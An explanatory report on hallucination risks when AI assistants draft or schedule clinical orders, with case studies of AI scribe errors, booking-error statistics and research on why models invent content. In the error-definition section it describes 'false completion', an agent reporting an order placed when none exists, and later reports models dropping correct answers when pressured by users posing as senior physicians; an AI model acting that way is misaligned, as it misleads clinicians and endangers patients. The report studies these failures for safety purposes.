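# Hallucination risks in clinical AI assistants that schedule or order medical procedures

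## What do these assistants do, and what counts as a hallucination?

A clinical AI assistant is software that uses a large language model to draft, place or schedule orders in patient care. A large language model is a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of writing. An order is a structured instruction in a patient's record to carry out a test, scan, referral, treatment or procedure. Earlier products turned a recorded consultation into a visit note and left the ordering to the doctor. In February 2026, Oracle and Epic, two large American suppliers of medical-record software, both released tools that also draft orders.

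Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their source material. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination in an order can lead hospital staff to book and perform a procedure on the wrong patient, for the wrong reason or on the wrong part of the body.

### The path of an order

Suppose a doctor decides that a patient with abdominal pain needs a CT scan, which builds cross-sectional images from X-rays. The doctor enters the order in the electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to keep patient records and place orders. Direct entry replaced orders sent by paper, telephone and fax, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry*, an archived page from AHRQ, the US health research agency. Placing an order is like filling in a web form. Columbia Radiology's *EPIC Diagnostic Radiology Order Guide* tells clinicians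 to type "CT", select the exact examination, complete every field marked with a red warning, and sign.

An order takes effect when a clinician signs it. Until then it can sit in the record as a pended order, filled in but not yet signed. According to Oracle's *Sign an Individual Order*, signing in its software moves the order from a "Needs Attention" panel to the patient's existing orders. Someone other than the signing clinician can fill in the order. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* describes a trial in gynecology practices in which the research team pends an order for a genetics consultation, and the clinician can sign it from an inbox without opening the patient's visit. The request then goes straight to a scheduling team, which contacts the patient.

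After a clinician orders a CT scan, radiology staff usually must choose a protocol, meaning the exact way to run the examination, including whether the patient needs contrast dye. At Niagara Health, a Canadian hospital group, the software places an outpatient order on a radiologist's protocol list as soon as the clinician signs it, according to the group's *CT and MRI Protocolling CPOE (Internal Orders)*. University of Wisconsin Radiology (2025) tells ordering clinicians that radiology chooses the protocol based on the symptoms, history and reason they typed in. The radiology staff were not at the visit, so they rely on those few typed lines for most of what they know about why the patient is coming.

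The order then goes to the scheduling desk. Washington Radiology's *Scheduling From an Ordered Accession* instructs staff to open the order and verify the patient, date, exam name, reason and referring provider's signature before they book. On the day of the appointment, the technologist, who operates the scanner, selects the patient from a worklist and checks the personal and order details. *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* describes how the radiology department's software builds that worklist from the order. According to *Active Learning of the HL7 Medical Standard*, software then copies the same details into the image file. A radiologist reads the images and approves a report. *Radiology appointment management in German hospitals* lists seven stages from order entry to the approved report.

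A referral is also an order, but it results in an appointment with another clinician or service instead of an image.

Programs outside the EHR can read and place orders through FHIR, the standard format and interface for exchanging data with health records, published by the standards body HL7. FHIR represents scans, blood tests, referrals and operations with the same type of record, a ServiceRequest, and each ServiceRequest covers a single procedure. HL7's *Resource ServiceRequest* lists the record's fields, which include the status (such as draft, active or revoked), the intent (such as proposal, plan or order), the patient, the procedure, the reason, the date of signing, and the body site, which may specify left or right. Only the status, the intent and the subject of the request are required. A request with no reason, body site or named procedure is still valid under the general standard,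 though a hospital can require more fields, as Columbia does with its red marks.

The status field matters most for AI systems. HL7's draft imaging guide, *FHIR Imaging ServiceRequest Profile IG* (2025), defines an active ServiceRequest as an authorization to perform the service. Under HL7's *ServiceRequest Definitions*, the requester controls whether a request is draft or active, and the requester can be a device. A proposal and a live order can therefore be nearly identical in the data, and the format does not require a human to turn one into the other. That requirement has to come from the product's design, the permissions a hospital grants it, and the rules on who may sign.

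### Three kinds of assistant

Assistants differ in how many of these steps they can complete without a person. A drafting assistant proposes notes or orders, which a person must accept before they take effect. An agent reads and writes to the patient record directly. A patient-facing system talks with patients and books their appointments.

The Oracle and Epic products are drafting assistants. On February 2, 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent would draft orders in the United States from the recorded conversation between doctor and patient. The drafts cover laboratory tests, imaging and other diagnostic studies, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* also lists referrals. A physician reviews and approves each order.

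People rarely say aloud everything that an order form requires. A doctor who says "let's get a CT" has not named the exam code or the location. Oracle says its software completes the order using earlier ordering activity, the patient's order history, the physician's favorite orders and the organization's preferences. This saves typing, but parts of a drafted order may come from habit or history, so even a reviewer who remembers the visit perfectly can find details that nobody mentioned.

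Epic released a similar tool the same month under the name AI Charting. It records the visit, drafts the note and, in Epic's words, "queues up orders based on the conversation." Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026) shows that by spring the company was calling the tool Chart with Art, after Art, its brand name for AI that serves clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that Epic's executives had earlier described a "shopping cart" that collects orders and documentation during the visit for the clinician to review and sign at the end.

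By August 2026, Epic and Oracle had both broadened their tools and kept the human review. Epic's Chart with Art was live in more than 70 specialties and still prepared drafts for a clinician to check, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The same article puts Epic's share of the hospital record software market at 43.7%, so Epic's choices about what a clinician sees before signing affect many patients. Oracle added billing codes, dictation and chart summaries. Oracle (2026) stated in its August announcement that clinicians "remain responsible for reviewing, editing, and signing all documentation."

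By contrast, an agent carries out a task through a series of tool calls, which are structured commands from the language model to other software. For example, an agent told to order a follow-up CT if the last one is more than six months old would search the record for the last scan, compare the dates, create the order if one is due, and report back. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the agent has permission to create active orders, an order can reach the scheduling desk without a clinician reviewing it.

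Agents that write orders into patient records are still being tested, but commercial tools for building agents are further along. Epic has built Agent Factory, a platform on which hospitals can create, run and monitor their own agents. Fierce Healthcare reports that early adopters were using it in August 2026 and that Epic plans a wide release in 2027. Epic's hospital example was a modest one, an agent at ECU Health that summarizes requests to its transfer center. Epic has also said that Penny, its AI for billing and operations, will eventually finish coding sessions and submit insurance appeals on its own, but these are administrative tasks that don't involve ordering procedures.

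Patient-facing systems already do more without staff. In August 2025, Epic launched Emmie, an AI to help patients with tasks such as scheduling appointments in its MyChart portal, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). Patients can also book by text message without logging in or waiting on hold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients*. Syllable, which sells voice and chat agents, goes furthest in its claims. Its *AI Agents Connected to Epic EHR* advertises software that checks a caller's identity against the record and books directly in Epic "without manual intervention."

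An assistant may therefore book an office visit without a human check. *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* notes that radiology departments require an order before they perform a study, so a CT scan still has one. A booking system can match the wrong patient or choose the wrong slot, but the order for the scan comes from outside that system.

### Defining the errors

Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways, which affects what their studies count. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. Their twelve types include invented drugs and nonexistent clinical trials, but also "decision-making hallucination," an unsuitable treatment plan that results from flawed reasoning. This broad definition suits a survey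 of possible harm, but it is less useful for orders. It gives the same name to a mix-up between left and right, which anyone can check against the recording, and a clinical choice on which two competent specialists may disagree.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that an evaluator must specify three things before calling an output a hallucination: a reference that fixes what is true, the part of that reference the model could see, and a policy for which source prevails when two disagree. The evaluator then splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

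In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is wrong if the reference is the passage, but right if the reference is the real world.

Medicine needs both references. For clinical orders, a hallucination is output that states as fact something false, or something unsupported by the source it should rest on. Output is unfaithful when it conflicts with the patient's own source, meaning the recorded visit or the record, or has no basis there. It is false when it contradicts medical knowledge. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same line between faithfulness and factuality. Kim and colleagues give an example of each. Amoxicillin for a patient whose notes document a severe penicillin allergy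 conflicts with the source. An instruction to apply glutaraldehyde, a disinfectant, to the gallbladder before removing it describes a surgical step that does not exist. (The amoxicillin example concerns a prescription, and the glutaraldehyde one a description of an operation; neither is an order for a procedure.)

Unfaithful output is the easier kind to check, at least in principle. *CuraView* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in hospital discharge summaries, deals only with unfaithful statements because software can compare each sentence with the patient's record. Software could similarly check orders drafted from a visit against the recording, if the clinic keeps it.

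Counting unsupported claims as hallucinations is slightly broader than Liu and colleagues' definition, which excludes claims whose truth is unknown. The difference mostly disappears for drafted orders, because a drafted order implies that the clinician decided on the procedure. If the recording is complete and is the authority on what the clinician decided, but contains no such decision, then that claim is false. This argument is weaker if the clinician decided after the recording ended, or if the software took a detail from the patient's order history, in which case the order history is the source to check.

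*Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a cardiology clinic using Epic's AI note-writing tool found the unsupported line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft visit note after a patient had talked about their cancer history. The same kind of error would look much the same in an order.

An omission is something that the source contains or the task requires but the output leaves out. Writers on AI-drafted notes often separate errors of omission from errors of commission, as *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* does. To find an omission, reviewers have to start from the source and look for what is missing in the output, because there is no wrong sentence for them to notice.

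False completion is an agent's report that it placed an order or did a check when it did not. The closest example in Liu and colleagues comes from web browsing. An agent that must click "Submit" on a payment page with only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons announces that it is clicking Submit. In a hospital, the equivalent is an agent that reports a CT as ordered when the record holds no such order. Strictly, this is a hallucination because the report contradicts the record. It deserves a separate name because its effect is closer to that of an omission. The patient waits for a scan that nobody will schedule, and only checking the record will reveal the error.

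The remaining kind of error is a defensible but wrong judgement, where the assistant has the facts right but proposes something most specialists would not. Liu and colleagues call the general form a planning error and distinguish it from hallucination.

### Four test cases

| Case | Compared with the visit and record | Compared with medical knowledge | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a drug the doctor only mentioned | No decision to prescribe it | May be reasonable | Hallucination (unfaithful) |
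| Scan of the left knee when the doctor and patient discussed the right | Contradicts the conversation | Nothing false | Hallucination (unfaithful) |
| Missing referral | The doctor asked for it; no order exists | Nothing to compare | Omission |
| Needless test that the doctor requested | Matches | Poor choice, no false statement | No assistant error |

Suppose the doctor says, "If this doesn't settle, we could try a steroid," and the assistant orders the steroid. The assistant has treated a possibility as a decision, but a check that only searches the transcript for the drug's name would pass the order. Liu and colleagues warn evaluators against dropping this kind of uncertainty when they split text into claims, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. For this order, the claim to test is that the doctor decided to prescribe the drug. The same error can happen when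 a doctor mentions a scan as a possibility.

The knee example, which seems the simplest of the four, is harder to classify when the sources disagree. The doctor may have said "right" by mistake when an earlier X-ray and the referral letter both concern the left knee. An order for the left knee would then contradict the recording but match the patient's record, and it may be what the doctor meant. The software can't safely default to either source, so it should show the conflict to the clinician. If the assistant had left the side blank, the error would be an omission, which the general FHIR standard permits.

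An assistant that leaves out a referral but reports "referral sent" has produced a false completion rather than an omission. If nobody at the visit raised a referral, its absence is an omission only if the assistant's task included suggesting one.

Whether a needless test is the assistant's error depends on who chose it. An assistant that accurately records a doctor's poor decision has done its job. If the assistant proposed the test itself, based on correct facts, it made an error of judgement. If it supported the proposal with a guideline that does not exist, it hallucinated, even if the test later turns out to be useful.

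## How does a false statement end in a booked procedure?

A London man was invited to diabetic eye screening after an AI tool put a false diagnosis of diabetes in his medical record. In the Fortune article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reconstructed the case from the patient's account and his records.

### The London case

The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests summaries and diagnosis codes for incoming medical documents. Around the time of the hospital visit, an entry labelled "generated by Annie AI" appeared in his record. It described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease," along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs and doses, all of it false. The entry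 did not mention tonsillitis, and the hospital it named, "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City," did not exist.

Dr. Matthew Noble, who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), said that a medical summariser, a staff member who condenses documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and begun a corrected version. The summariser was then distracted and accidentally saved the original.

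When the screening letter came, the patient briefly wondered whether he had diabetes without knowing it, then decided it was an administrative mistake. The next day he went for a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his record and found the AI summaries. He later requested the full record and traced the diagnosis to Annie's entry.

Nolan infers the link, writing that the invitation was "presumedly" based on the false summary. The inference is reasonable because diabetes first entered the record through that summary. If the practice also saved a diagnosis code for diabetes, recall software that selects patients by code could have sent the invitation without anyone reading the summary again.

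Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person must review every document before the practice files it or acts on it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. They can both be right, because a person makes the slip, but the number of false summaries determines how often a slip affects a patient. Suppose staff accidentally save the uncorrected version once in every 200 times they find a false summary. A practice that finds five false summaries a year would expect one such slip in 40 years, while a practice that finds 500 would expect two or three every year.

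It was also lucky that the patient had a blood test the next day and knew enough about his own health to contradict the record. The NHS worker warned that many elderly or less literate patients might never learn of such an error.

### Four routes to the schedule

In London, the error that got through was a false diagnosis. A false statement can also reach the schedule through a drafted order, an agent's choice of the wrong patient or code, or a mistake in booking a correct order.

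Practices use recall and referral rules to select patients whose records meet set conditions, so a false diagnosis or symptom in a record can trigger an appointment that no clinician chose. AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note or letter, can introduce such errors. *AI scribes in practice* (Haysom, 2025) gives examples collected from doctors at a webinar run by Avant, an Australian medical insurer. When one doctor asked a patient about chest pain, the patient said no but the scribe wrote yes. In a clinic that refers every patient with new chest pain for a heart test, this error could lead to a referral.

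A drafted order can also misstate what the doctor decided. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation, from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. The scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A drafting assistant that made the same error could draft an order for the thumb splint, and the clinician could easily accept it because the splint did come up during the visit.

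Some drafts contain requests that nobody made. According to Crooks and Liars (2026), a news blog, the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, found that an AI scribe had invented referrals for blood tests or therapy. An invented referral in a note leads to a booking only if someone acts on it. In a tool that also drafts orders, the same invention would need only a signature to reach the scheduling desk.

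AI scribes can also confuse left and right. Sean Stevens, a general practitioner (GP) in Perth who advises a scribe company, told Australia's ABC News that recording the wrong side of the body is "the classic" error (Cockburn, 2026, *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*).

An agent can write a well-formed order in the wrong patient's record. This error is hard to catch because the identifiers can be correct for the wrong patient, as they were in a case of human error. *Quarterly Update on Wrong-Site Surgery* (Clarke and Waddell, 2014) describes a patient scheduled for a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe) and a feeding tube. The patient needed neither procedure. The surgeon had given the scheduler the wrong name. Staff checked the record number and birthdate, and both were correct. But the patient's husband knew of no surgery, and staff found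 no consent form or orders and did not send the patient to the operating room.

If an agent chose the wrong one of two patients with the same surname, it would copy the name, number and birthdate from that patient's record. Those details would all agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. To catch it, someone would have to ask whether this patient had any reason to need the procedure.

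The danger also exists when a person moves the text by hand. Baird's *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI* describes a trainee GP in Australia who had used ChatGPT to write medical documents and, through their own error, uploaded a referral letter to another patient's record.

Choosing the wrong code has a similar result. If a surgeon wants a shoulder arthroscopy, in which they look inside the joint with a small camera, and the agent selects the code for a knee arthroscopy, the order will still be complete and valid. Clarke and Waddell report a human version of this mistake, in which the schedule listed a left shoulder arthroscopy and the physician's orders listed the left knee.

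Finally, staff or software can make a mistake when booking a correct order. In another of Clarke and Waddell's cases, the surgeon's notes and the consent form called for surgery on a joint in the left foot, but the surgeon's office scheduled it for the right foot. In a third case, the office booked an open hernia repair for a patient who had agreed to a keyhole operation, and staff spent 18 minutes getting the correct instruments. A patient-facing system could make similar mistakes, such as booking a phone call when the patient needs an examination, or a follow-up scan in six days when the doctor asked for one in six months.

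Oracle and Epic both rely on the clinician's signature, which protects against only some of these errors. If a drafted order names the wrong side of the body, the error is on the screen when the clinician signs. But an automatic recall may involve no order to sign, and a booking error happens after the signature.

### False entries by AI scribes in 2026

AI scribes are now common enough for their errors to reach the news. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents to a Royal Australian College of General Practitioners survey regularly used one in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024.

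The patient in that headline, Rebecca Green, had agreed to let a urologist use AI to transcribe her first appointment. She had surgery for kidney stones in March 2026 and afterwards read the urologist's letter to her GP. It contained a false claim that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and listed this as a possible cause of earlier bleeding around the kidneys. The urologist apologized and corrected the letter. She told Green she could not determine how the claim got there, though it appeared to come from the "dictation or transcription process."

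The letter did not cause the operation, which came first, and neither Cockburn nor Gefen reports any change in Green's later treatment. The error could still have discouraged a test, because a doctor who believed that mushrooms explained the bleeding might have stopped looking for another cause.

England's patient watchdog, Healthwatch, gathered 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One came from a health professional who found a misdiagnosis in the summary of her own care. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which cites the Guardian, her test result was "null demyelination," meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null" and so recorded a serious diagnosis.

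The other errors in that report concerned medicines. One scribe replaced a drug with another that had a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine. A third recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web distinguishes such errors from hallucinations on the grounds that the software had only garbled real sentences. But the Prozac advice did not come from any real sentence, and a reversed test result is unfaithful to its source.

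The woman with the false demyelination diagnosis called the experience "very traumatising," and staff eventually corrected the summary. Neither Healthwatch nor The Next Web reports that anyone booked a scan or referral because of the error. The missing migraine instruction could have interrupted treatment, but The Next Web does not report whether it did.

These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because people chose to send their stories to Healthwatch. Healthwatch states that it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes, and one patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Staff at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, also reported that their note-taking software often produced inaccurate notes that needed correction, according to the OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory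 Rollback Proposals* (2026).

Repeated stories can also make errors seem more numerous than they are. Cockburn cites a report by the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch that describes two scribe errors. One named the wrong breast in a cancer diagnosis, and the other falsely stated that someone had epilepsy. Doctors had already given Haysom examples of both by January 2025, so the two sources may describe the same two errors rather than four separate ones.

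### Wrong bookings before AI

People book the wrong operation without any help from AI, and studies of their mistakes show how far a wrong booking can travel.

At one Scottish health board, operating teams recorded every error they found in the day's operating list, either at the morning briefing or during the safety checks before each procedure. *Incidence of Wrong-Site Surgery List Errors for a 2-Year Period*, by Geraghty, Ferguson and colleagues, reports 86 errors of side, site or procedure in 29,480 cases between May 2013 and April 2015, or about 1 in 343. The rate was highest in eye surgery, at 1 in 87. The teams recorded no wrong-side, wrong-site or wrong-procedure operations. The count leaves out errors that staff corrected before the day of surgery, so the full rate of booking errors was probably higher.

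*Characteristics and costs of surgical scheduling errors* (2012) reports 151 booking errors in 17,606 operations at an American institution over seven months, a rate of 0.86%. The study used a broader definition of error, and according to Geraghty and colleagues, 77 of the 151 concerned the side, site or procedure, so the comparable rate is 0.44%.

*Risk Factors for Wrong-Site Surgery* (Taylor and Yonash, 2024) examines 1,166 reports of errors in schedules and consent forms from Pennsylvania hospitals and surgical centers. *Failed Organizational and Departmental Processes May Lead to Errors in Radiology Services* (GantNews, 2011) gives figures from 652 radiology events reported in the same state in 2009. Neither source gives the total number of procedures, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

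| Source | Errors counted | Rate | Wrong side | Wrong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geraghty and colleagues | 86 operating list errors | 0.29% | 72% | 14% |
| *Characteristics and costs of surgical scheduling errors* | 151 booking errors | 0.86% | 36% | 9% |
| Taylor and Yonash | 1,166 schedule and consent error reports | Unknown | 69% | 24% |
| GantNews | 652 radiology events | Unknown | 15% | 50% (procedure or test) |

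Wrong-side errors are the largest group in the Scottish study and the Pennsylvania surgical reports. In radiology, half the events involved the wrong procedure or test and another 30% the wrong patient. The radiology figures may be the better guide to current AI tools, which draft orders for imaging and laboratory tests. But those figures combine ordering and scheduling errors with failures to verify the patient or procedure.

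Geraghty and colleagues describe three ways a wrong entry on an operating list can contribute to a wrong operation. Someone may copy the entry onto the consent form and later documents. Staff may set up the room and equipment for the wrong side. If errors are frequent, staff may come to treat mismatches between documents as normal and stop raising them.

Clarke and Waddell describe a patient who needed keyhole surgery on the left side of the chest. The consent form, the chest X-ray and the patient all indicated the left, but the schedule listed the right, and staff had prepared the room for a right-sided operation. They discovered the conflict and delayed the case.

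That error could be caught because the other sources were still correct. An assistant that drafts the note, the order and the referral letter from one misheard sentence could put the same error in all three, so staff who compared the documents would find no discrepancy.

Some booking errors reach the patient. Geraghty and colleagues cite a 2014 review that linked 59 of 541 wrong-site procedures, or 11%, to incorrect information from the surgeon's office. In 34 of the 59, the surgeon operated on the wrong side, and in 15 the patient had the wrong procedure. The remaining ten involved the wrong site, such as the wrong finger, or the wrong level of the spine. Clarke and Waddell put the office's share at 9%, counting inadequate as well as incorrect information.

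Staff stop many other booking errors in time. Patient Safety Solutions describes an earlier study in which scheduling was the most commonly cited factor in reports of wrong-site errors but contributed to only a minority of the events that reached a patient. In *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses*, 60% of respondents had experienced a wrong procedure being planned.

AI-drafted orders could remove some of these errors. Geraghty and colleagues list spoken booking requests, unapproved abbreviations and illegible handwriting among the causes of incorrect scheduling, and a structured electronic order avoids all three. They also cite the Mayo Clinic, where a new electronic scheduling system significantly reduced scheduling errors in gynecology and colorectal surgery. An assistant might therefore prevent more booking errors than it introduces, but testing this would require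 comparing bookings made with and without one in the same hospital.

### Has an assistant's error led to an operation?

None of the AI cases above involved a doctor performing an invasive procedure because of a language model's error. The London case, which involved an invitation to an eye check, came closest to an unnecessary procedure. The absence of a published case is weak evidence that no such procedure has taken place.

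Hospitals often fail to report even serious surgical errors. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes six wrong-side errors that came to light in 2006. The incident reporting system had picked up only two. Staff discovered three more on scans after surgery and the last during a repeat operation. US hospitals report only 2% of the most serious patient-safety events to The Joint Commission, their main accreditor, according to *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Wrong-Site Surgeries*.

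When someone does report an error, the AI's part in it may not be visible. A clinician who signs a drafted order is recorded as its author. Green's urologist could not work out where the mushrooms had come from, even with a specific complaint to investigate. The London patient could trace his false diagnosis because the entry carried Annie's name. Without that label, he might have continued to think the invitation was an administrative mistake. Noble classified the case as human error, and a search of incident reports for AI failures could miss a case filed that way.

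Unnecessary procedures are also harder to notice than operations on the wrong side. If an assistant invents a reason for a CT scan, the technologist may scan the right patient and body part, exactly as ordered. A normal result would look like good news rather than a sign that the scan was unnecessary.

There has also been little time for a case to appear. Oracle and Epic released their order-drafting tools in February 2026, and agents that write orders are still in testing. Wrong-site surgery is rare. Geraghty and colleagues cite one estimate of roughly 1 in 100,000 operations, though some procedures have much higher rates. If AI-drafted bookings tripled that rate, 100,000 operations would produce about three wrong-site cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

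## Why do language models produce false clinical content?

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Kim and colleagues trace hallucinations to training that favors likely wording over verified fact. The false entry in the London patient's record included a hospital name, a street address and a list of drugs with doses, as a real hospital letter would. Software that has learned what such letters look like can produce all of these without any factual basis.

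Experiments point to four triggers for false output: a false detail in the input, a record the model saw only part of, a mistake about time or cause, and an empty required field.

### False details in the input

In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how language models handle made-up medical terms. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, and asked the models about them, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. An answer failed if it treated the invention as real and passed if it questioned the term or left it out. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, notes that the researchers ran six models under three conditions, which produced 5,400 answers.

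With default settings, the six models failed in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). Many answers repeated the term and explained the non-existent condition in confident detail. When the researchers added a one-line warning that the input might contain mistakes, the average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 53% to 23%.

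The third condition lowered the "temperature," the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. This made no real difference. Less randomness should have helped if the models had failed through unlucky word choices, so the result suggests that elaborating on the invented term was the most likely way for the text to continue.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented content in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A warning prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, so in most of these cases it could recognize that something was wrong but did not do so without the warning.

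Lavinda found the same pattern in a very small chemistry test in July 2026. When asked for a routine evaluation of laboratory results, the free version of ChatGPT caught three of five planted errors. It caught the other two after being told that a teaching assistant had found an unspecified problem. In one of those two cases, ChatGPT found the error without fully repairing it. It spotted the wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on that unit.

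A hospital could put a warning in every prompt, and the GPT-5 result is a good reason to try it. But every case in the Mount Sinai study contained a made-up detail, so the study could not measure how often a warning makes a model flag true information as doubtful. ChatGPT also raised speculative concerns about Lavinda's correct results. In a clinic, an assistant given a warning might flag a rare but real disease or a new test, and clinicians who see too many of these flags may stop reading them.

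The planted terms also differ from most false details in a real record. A model can recognize an imaginary syndrome from general medical knowledge, but that knowledge can't show that a patient doesn't have a real disease, such as the diabetes in the London patient's record. Unless something else in the record contradicts the diagnosis, an assistant that accepts it and drafts a request for eye screening is responding sensibly to bad information. The experiment was easier than the hospital problem in this respect, though it was also harsher in another, because few real referral letters mention diseases that don't exist.

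The harm a false premise does depends on what it is about. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Content that could change a treatment decision appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of answers to the other questions. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because an answer could count as describing an invented treatment protocol only if the question contained an invention. Comparisons among the questions with inventions are more informative. Content that could change a treatment decision appeared in 70% of answers to those about measurement and biomechanics, where most inventions were protocols, concepts or equations, but in no answers to those about invented trials, people and citations.

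Models can also abandon a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user pushes a wrong reading of a medical image, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, dropped its correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Pressure was most effective when users presented themselves as senior physicians, which matters because a drafting assistant works for such physicians and they sometimes misspeak.

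### Working from part of the record

A language model can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. A patient with years of illness may have a record too long to fit, so the surrounding software often selects which parts the model receives. If the software leaves out a note, the output will lack that information, and it becomes false when it describes the selected parts as the full record. For example, if last month's CT scan appears only in a note that was left out, an assistant may write "no recent imaging" and draft an order for a scan the patient has already had.

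Researchers at Mount Sinai studied this kind of selection in Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patient records inside the EHR. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they examined 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, and the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers built software to split summaries into single facts and check each one. In the main set of 671 summaries, the software flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, an average of about seven out of 60 facts per summary.

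The checking software agreed with physicians on 96.95% of facts, but this validation covered only five summaries. Even if every disagreement had been a false alarm, and false alarms were equally common in the main set, the hallucination rate would still be near 9%.

Clinicians copy text from one note to the next, and a handful of well-chosen notes can cover a hospital stay, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling the use of so few notes cherry-picking. The two figures also don't establish that unread notes caused the unsupported facts.

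Stanford's experience suggests that giving a model access to more of a patient's record does not solve the problem of false content. Its ChatEHR system can load a patient's entire history, which it splits into chunks if it exceeds the model's context window. The user chooses which types of data and what period to include. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) checked 719 summaries that clinicians generated between September and December 2025. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the source text and 1.60 contradicted it, such as a laboratory value given as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

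The difference between Stanford's two errors per summary and Mount Sinai's seven may not be due to fuller access, because the hospitals used different checking methods and their summaries may have differed in length and difficulty. However, most of the Stanford errors misstated something the record contained, so the model made them even though the correct information was available.

Records also change while doctors are using them. Sun and Sun (2026), in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, followed a senior GP in Shenzhen, China, who used a hospital AI assistant for three months. In one complex case, the assistant first favored a clotting disorder, but specialists later supported a diagnosis of spinal cord inflammation. Sun and Sun point out that doctors revise their view as results arrive, whereas an assistant's answer is based on the documents it had when someone asked. An order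 drafted in the morning can therefore request a test that the afternoon's results make unnecessary.

### Mistakes about time and cause

A model may have every relevant fact and still connect them wrongly. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models, seven general-purpose and four with extra medical training, on seven medical tasks that covered reasoning and finding information. The typical general-purpose model gave answers free of hallucinations 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the typical medical model.

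That is surprising if hallucinations come mainly from a lack of medical knowledge. *Med-HEAL* (2026) found a similar gap on questions about hospital discharge summaries. The medical model BioMistral answered 53.8% correctly, while the general models Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 both exceeded 89%. The general models were also larger, so neither comparison proves that medical training does harm. Kim and colleagues argue that broad knowledge and strong reasoning protect against hallucination better than narrow medical training does. Their data fit that view, but they tested only four medical models, so the result depends heavily on which ones they chose.

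Their second experiment tested reasoning more directly by asking models to work through a problem step by step before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. This significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The share of hallucination-free answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. *Med-HEAL* reported mixed results with the same method, with modest benefits only for the stronger models. Writing out the steps can help a model correct a contradiction, but a model that reasons poorly can also write out a bad argument and base its answer on it.

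Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about cause or time, rather than to missing knowledge. Stanford's staff found related errors in faulty ChatEHR summaries from the system's pilot. The summaries put events in the wrong order, confused numbers, credited an action to the wrong person, or inferred the wrong plan of care. One summary, for example, presented a lung workup as a heart workup.

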